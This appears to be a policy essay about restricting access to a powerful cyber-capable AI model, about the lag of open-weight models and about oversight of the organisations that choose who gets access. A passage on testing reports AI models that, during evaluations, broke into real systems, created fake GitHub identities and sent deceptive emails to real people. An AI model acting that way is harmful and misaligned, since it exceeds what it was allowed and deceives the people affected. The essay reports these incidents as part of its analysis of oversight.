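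AlphaFold 3 is good evidence of how fast competent groups can copy a published method, since its paper explained the design in detail and most of the training data was public. Anthropic has published no such account of Mythos, so a rival has more to work out for itself. AlphaFold 3 is poor evidence of how much a delay of several months helps defenders. DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts, but it also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, and nobody was using the delay to prepare defenses against an attack.

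### How far open-weight models trail

Recent estimates put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best hosted ones at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both kinds on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks. On the networks, it matched only Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed.

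In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on an index of hacking tests kept by the research group Epoch AI.

The lag in general ability seems to be shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. If that length doubles every 5.5 months for hosted models, a 4.4-month lag means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

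How far an open-weight model lags behind hosted models depends on when the count stops. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts from when a public hosted model first reached the open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, only because 29 more days had passed. Defenders should plan around the lower figure, since their lead over attackers ends on the day attackers can download an equal model.

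The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the public results may understate the lag of open-weight models. AISI's estimate probably overstates it slightly, because its testers did little to get the best out of the models.

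A model's general scores can be quite misleading about its hacking ability. In July, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) compared Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, with Anthropic's public model. A week later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious result, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average.

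Kimi K3 was still capable enough to be dangerous. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, but many small organisations have none either. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### How long Mythos stayed ahead

In mid-2026 Anthropic expected other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, gives an outside estimate of the lead. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write exploits, and drew a trend line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

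Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, meaning that models improving at the old pace would have reached its April score in about November. That doesn't mean every rival was seven months behind. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as powerful as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explained that some of the disagreement about Mythos and GPT-5.5 arose because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and because both models scored so close to the maximum on several older tests that nobody could see the difference.

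The lead in finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing brought a large increase in spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This fits Cloudflare's experience that public models could do much of the searching.

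It is debatable whether an open-weight model has caught up with Mythos Preview. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argues that GLM-5.3, released in August, crossed that threshold "by all measures". Under Barry's estimate of six to seven months, the answer again depends on the date from which one counts back. Counting back from August gives early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed, while counting back from mid-October gives about when it launched. GLM-5.3 is probably slightly worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

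The hosted models have improved in the meantime. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards turned off, took over the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

This weakens the objection that a new institution would open too late to be useful. A unit built only to guard Mythos Preview would have little left to guard by now. But if hosted models keep a lead of about six months, a unit that receives each new model will always have capabilities that criminals lack. It also has to recruit staff and write procedures only once, so if setup took three months, it would lose half of its first six-month lead but far less of the next one.

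### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can try to lengthen the lead by publishing a model that is worse at hacking. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training so that the open release wouldn't extend what freely available models can do, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

Moonshot tested the effect of the cuts using a set of real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts exploited 90.5% of them, the published version exploited 81%, and Kimi K3, released just over three months earlier, exploited 33.3%. The cuts therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The rest seems to have come from general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove.

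The cuts still helped somewhat, because the published model fails on 19% of the flaws instead of 9.5%. But an attacker may use another model, such as DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. Anyone with suitable data and hardware could also train the missing skills back into K3.1 Pro. One developer's restrictions delay attackers very little unless its main rivals adopt them too.

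### Futile, or worth a few months?

People who think restriction is futile can make a strong case from these numbers. The capabilities that Anthropic kept from the public in April were mostly available to download within the year. Criminals only have to wait, while thousands of honest defenders go without those capabilities. The restriction may also have been less necessary than its supporters thought. Lambert wrote in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more attacks, but by accelerating what was already happening rather than causing a sudden change.

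Lambert became less sure later that month, after a wave of critical flaws in widely used software that people called "Black October". He largely stood by the argument but conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and turbulent period. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack.

AISI calls the same lag preparation time, because defenders who have the best models can find and repair flaws before criminals get models that can exploit them. On this view, four months is plenty for a cloud company that can repair its own servers overnight, but far too little for a hospital that depends on the makers of its infusion pumps to fix them. Open-source maintainers are in a position more like the hospital's, since they had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by November.

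A fix also protects users only once it reaches their machines, and publishing it can put them at greater risk until then. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. If a software maker takes three weeks to deliver an update, attackers may have that long to exploit the flaw.

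Even a hint about a software flaw may be enough for others to find an exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch was available, using little more than a rough idea of what it concerned. A specialist unit would therefore have to keep even the subject of its findings secret until the flaw is fixed.

A lead of a few months helps less in biology than in software, because protecting people against a new pathogen takes longer than patching a program. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's sequence to emergency authorisation, and that was extraordinarily fast. The new American rules for DNA suppliers don't take full effect until October 2027, so a seven-month lead that began today would run out before then. We also have no good public estimate of how far open-weight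 models trail in biology, and AISI warns against inferring one from hacking tests.

The most useful evidence would be the time between discovering a flaw and installing its repair, measured separately for browsers, hospital devices, factory equipment and so on. Nobody publishes this in a form that can be compared with the lead a restriction provides. If half the machines of one kind are repaired within two months, a six-month lead is clearly worth having for that kind. If repairing half takes three years, the lead removes only about 11% of the danger, and the money might do more good replacing the machines.

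Researchers could also test the effect directly. Each time a developer publishes a powerful open-weight model, they could run it, with permission, against copies of a sample of hospitals' current systems and copies from six months earlier. If the model breaks into most of the old copies and few of the new ones, the repairs made during the lead were worth the restriction. If it breaks into both equally often, defenders didn't use the lead to make their systems any harder for the model to break into.

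The number of attacks matters too, but the number of newly disclosed flaws is a poor measure of it because disclosures rise when defenders are doing well. "Black October" could therefore be evidence for either side. Insurers and incident responders could compare the number of break-ins that used newly discovered flaws with the number that used stolen passwords, which better exploit-writing should affect much less. A jump in the first kind alone, soon after the release of GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro, would be good evidence that the restriction had been preventing some attacks. If there were no jump over the next year, that would favour Lambert's original view, unless the repair figures showed that defenders had closed the flaws in time.

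## Who picks the intermediaries and who checks them

Whoever decides which defenders get early access has power, even if the lead lasts only a few months. A security firm with Mythos can sell tests that a rival without it can't match. If only five specialist units had the model, other testing firms would lose that work, and a hospital turned away by one unit would have few other places to go.

AI companies already make choices like this. Axios reported in June 2026 that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms had long competed on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also needed access to models. Selective access also lets developers earn money from models they consider too dangerous to release. Anthropic sells its own security scanner, so it competes with some of the firms that apply for access. These commercial interests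 don't mean that developers choose badly.

Other choices come close to foreign policy. A developer that gives a country's utilities and ministries early access helps them repair their systems before attackers get a similar model. If two groups claim to govern a country, or an elected government begins to jail its opponents, the developer has to decide whose agencies count as defenders. Staff at an American company may also think first of the systems Americans use. When Anthropic picked Glasswing's first members, it had no agreed criteria and answered to no outside body. Critics think this leaves too much political judgement to any private company, partly because the next developer to take the lead may be less careful.

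*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, an American foreign policy think tank, argues that export controls and limited releases concentrate power in government agencies as well as companies, and draw money and attention away from patching. It favours making systems more resilient and keeping open models available. The Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, but fears that less friendly companies will exploit the precedent. Restricted access can also help with patching, since Glasswing's members used their early access to find and fix flaws. But restriction and patching still compete for officials' time and budgets, and the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, for 2027.

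Governments can also use access to these models as a tool of state power. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how decisions about who may use the models have moved from ordinary politics into national security, where few people can see or question them. The export order of June 2026 cut off allied countries overnight. RUSI fears that such episodes will push other governments towards Chinese open-weight models, which no American gatekeeper controls. It also warns that without a common standard, each developer must bargain with Washington alone. A company is poorly placed to refuse a nominally voluntary request when the Pentagon has just labelled it a supply-chain risk, as it did Anthropic.

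### Flaws that only the unit knows about

A specialist unit learns about flaws before anyone has fixed them, and a government that runs the unit may want to keep some secret for spying, as the US National Security Agency did with the flaw behind its EternalBlue exploit. After the exploit leaked, attackers used it in the WannaCry outbreak of May 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England.

In early 2014, the Obama administration announced that the NSA must disclose flaws in common software unless it had a clear national security or law enforcement use for them (Schneier 2016, *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*). That exception is very broad, because a flaw in widely used software is nearly always useful to spies.

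The NSA's secret store of exploitable flaws may have been fairly small. Fortune (2016) reported that a researcher named Healey used interviews, public documents and budgets to estimate that the agency held only dozens. Most of the audience at a hacking conference had guessed hundreds. But even a small store can be dangerous, since a single exploit, EternalBlue, did great harm.

An AI unit could accumulate many more. Thousands of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects still have no known patch. The maintainers have the reports too, and many of the flaws may be hard to exploit. But a thief who stole the list, or a government that forced Anthropic to hand it over, would have many unpatched flaws that they could try to exploit.

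### Somebody has to decide

Supporters of restriction reply that someone decides in any case. Under broad access, the developer decides which requests its filters block. If it publishes the model's weights instead, it makes one decision for everybody and can't reverse it.

Officials may also want a say when a developer plans to widen access. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. Officials had security concerns, and reportedly also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve these organisations without hindering the government's own use. Anthropic responded that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

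About a month later, Anthropic admitted some 150 organisations, twice as many as it had first proposed. In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others, but didn't explain why officials had changed their minds. The episode partly supports the reply, because taking the decision away from the company could have given it to officials who were competing with the applicants for the same computers. But it's also a good reason to have someone outside both the company and the government review the decision.

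Another reply is that a developer can choose organisations by how much depends on them, and publish its reasons. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Such an estimate leaves less room for favouritism than a judgement about who seems trustworthy. However, Anthropic was describing organisations it had already chosen, and it didn't set a threshold that applicants could check themselves against.

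Selecting by criticality also favours very large organisations. If 200 regional hospitals each serve 500,000 people, together they serve 100 million, but none comes close to that alone. A specialist unit working for all 200 would reach that figure, so published criteria should count the people an applicant's clients serve.

Supporters also point out that membership has widened, from a few dozen organisations to a programme that individuals can join. This is decent evidence that Anthropic doesn't want to restrict membership permanently. It is weaker support for specialist intermediaries, because that scheme depends on keeping the number of operators small. The scheme can accept more clients, but very few operators will still be chosen.

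### Developer, government or independent laboratory

Three kinds of organisation could plausibly host a unit: the developer, a government body, or an independent laboratory that neither of them controls.

The developer has the most to gain from running the service well, because a scandal would hurt its sales, but it also has reasons to favour customers who pay more. A government body doesn't depend on sales but may have other uses for what it finds. The NSA, for example, breaks into foreign systems and has used Mythos Preview, and its director now decides which models count as dangerous enough for early government review. An independent laboratory would have neither conflict, but it would depend on its funders and on a developer willing to supply the model.

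The developer knows its model best, while the government knows more about which gangs and hostile states are attacking whom. But governments don't always use the experts they have. The Treasury leads Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse for software flaws, partly because large banks were among the first users of Mythos. Experts quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the Treasury lacked the knowledge to manage it. CISA helps run Gold Eagle, but *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that the agency was missing from the administration's new AI task force.

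The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has helped researchers and software makers deal with newly found flaws for decades, is the closest thing this field has to an independent laboratory. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC didn't have the money for enough analysts to handle a programme of Gold Eagle's size, and that reports could wait weeks or months. CERT/CC's parent institute also relies on federal funding, so the center is independent of developers but much less so of the government.

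All three kinds of host have let models reach real targets during tests. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations are one example. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports two others. Irregular, a private testing company, misconfigured an evaluation in which a Meta model broke into another company's systems and changed them. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its own tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards, as a specialist unit might have to do for a realistic test.

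An accident like that raises the question of who would pay for the damage. Existing American law helps mainly with sharing information. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that a 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits when they share warnings about threats and ways to counter them. As of early September, the law was due to expire at the end of the month, and the firm advised companies to consider protecting themselves by contract as well. The law probably wouldn't cover a unit whose test shut down a hospital's scanners. A large developer could pay for such damage, though its contracts might limit what it owed. A small laboratory would need insurance, and a client seeking compensation from the federal government would face special legal limits.

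Clients' trust may matter more than any of this, because clients can decline to take part. According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Gold Eagle's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. Moussouris said researchers and software makers had built that trust with CERT/CC and had working relationships with CISA, but had neither with the Treasury. The June export order probably damaged trust as well. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Foreign hospitals would have more reason to worry, because a similar order could cut them off from an American unit no matter who ran it.

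An independent laboratory therefore looks like the host best able to win clients' trust, but also the hardest to fund. Dividing the work would be one way to get most of the benefits. The developer would supply the model and technical help, the laboratory would run it and handle requests, and a public body outside the intelligence services would choose and fund the laboratory. Nobody has tried this with a high-risk AI model, though Houston's independent forensic laboratory is a partial precedent.

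### What the June order set up

The United States already has some parts of such a system. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigned duties to several agencies and made cooperation by companies voluntary. It required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. It also required CISA to issue directives and guidance to make security tools, including advanced models where appropriate, easier to get for organisations "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". That could help the regional hospital, but the order doesn't specify whether such organisations would operate a model themselves or receive results from somebody who does.

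The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened in mid-July. The White House (2026) announced that it had already begun collecting and ranking flaws from across industries. Reports arrive through a system run by Carnegie Mellon, where software and AI sort them before they go to CERT/CC's analysts. Gold Eagle can't make anyone fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) described it as mainly a way to coordinate, and noted that the administration hadn't specified at launch who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

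Gold Eagle could still remove duplicate reports, tell a hospital which patch to install first and share one user's repair for old software with everyone else who runs it. It is less likely to coordinate the search for flaws, because researchers around the world can ignore it. Industry groups have also launched rival projects, including one from the Linux Foundation. Moussouris called a central collection of unpatched flaws "a juicy target". Both Gold Eagle and a specialist unit would have this weakness, since an attacker could break into one database instead of more than a thousand separate projects.

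The June order also provided for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government early access to certain models and work with it to select the "trusted partners" who get them next. The order rules out using this part to create a compulsory licence. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models qualify.

Officials reviewed the framework with the companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Nolan reported that the list of trusted partners was also secret, and that smaller developers feared the largest firms were shaping rules that would entrench those firms' own position. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who has co-sponsored a bill on the subject, wants a civilian agency to do this work where the public can question it.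 The technical test might reveal how to carry out an attack, which is a good reason to keep it secret, but that reason hardly applies to the rules for choosing partners. RUSI contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, a published law that sets out when the EU's AI Office may demand access to a model for evaluation.

### Outside auditors by the end of December

The companies have since promised some outside scrutiny. In September, six of them signed an accord with the White House that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as self-regulation. The accord initially set no dates, but on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says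 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies must also have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and they will aim for an independent committee of each board to meet and review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

These commitments don't require the auditors to examine who gets access. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the White House described their job as monitoring model safety. The controls are meant to stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could pass a company whose models behave perfectly but which gives access only to its best customers. Gold Eagle deals with flaws, so it has no role in decisions about access either.

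The government takes part in some access decisions. Under the June order it can help select trusted partners, and it reviews applications for Anthropic's highest tier jointly with the company. But this involvement leaves it poorly placed to review those decisions afterward. No public body in the United States is currently responsible for hearing complaints from hospitals or testing firms that a developer has wrongly refused. The order also creates no rights that a refused applicant could enforce against the government in court.

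### Rules for the people who choose

Other institutions have already tried most of the checks that an access programme would need.

| Check | Where people have tried it | What is missing for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Anthropic's three tiers of verified access | Public rules for choosing the US government's trusted partners |
| Appeals | US approvals to handle dangerous pathogens; British hacking warrants | An independent body that can overturn a developer's refusal |
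| Conflict-of-interest rules | New York's forensic biology laboratory, where analysts can't review their own cases | A rule against judging applications from competitors |
| Outside audit of logs | IPCO's inspections of British police and intelligence agencies | A duty to let auditors see records of access and use |
| Expiry dates | FBI approvals for pathogen work, which last at most three years; MCNP licences, which end when the user changes jobs | A fixed term for the organisations that hold the capability |

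Appeals are probably the most urgent issue, because automated checks make mistakes. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quoted a support reply saying that verification "does not support retries or appeals" and that staff couldn't override or explain a result. One user's complaint doesn't show how often this happens. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, OpenAI apologised for an error in its verification process. After correcting the technical fault, it had removed some individuals' access, and they had to apply again with no guarantee of getting it back.

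Allowing appeals needn't show a forger which document to improve. A reviewer who had no part in the first decision could read the full file, overturn a mistake and give the applicant only a short answer. Britain has a version of this for hacking warrants. If a judge refuses to approve a warrant, the agency can usually ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide whether to approve it.

A unit might be tempted to keep some flaws secret. The United States already spreads that decision among several agencies through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which includes departments that want to use a flaw and departments that want it fixed. The White House published the process's rules in 2017, but the NSA runs its secretariat, and the public rarely learns what it decides. A stronger rule for an AI unit would forbid it to withhold flaws and let it only delay disclosure for a fixed period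 while the maker prepares a patch.

Auditors can check logs only if someone keeps them. An earlier version of Anthropic's verification programme required members to let the company retain their data. Some organisations can now take part without agreeing to this, so an auditor would have to get the records from the organisation being audited. A specialist unit would be simpler to audit because it would keep all its records in one place. The auditor should also see the applications the unit refused, since comparing them with the accepted ones may be the only way to detect favouritism.

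Fixed terms would limit the damage from a bad choice of intermediary. Glasswing's members moved into Anthropic's top tier without a new review for current models, so an organisation chosen in a hurry in April could keep its privileged position without competing for it. If each specialist unit held its role for three years and then had to compete with other applicants to keep it, a poor one would eventually lose it. The term shouldn't be much shorter, because a unit that might close next year would struggle to recruit.

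The restriction could also have an expiry date. An outside body could review it every six months and lift it once a freely available model had the same capability, unless the developer could show that the restriction was still preventing harm. Without such a review, the units and the people who chose them would have good reason to keep the restriction in place after it had stopped preventing harm.
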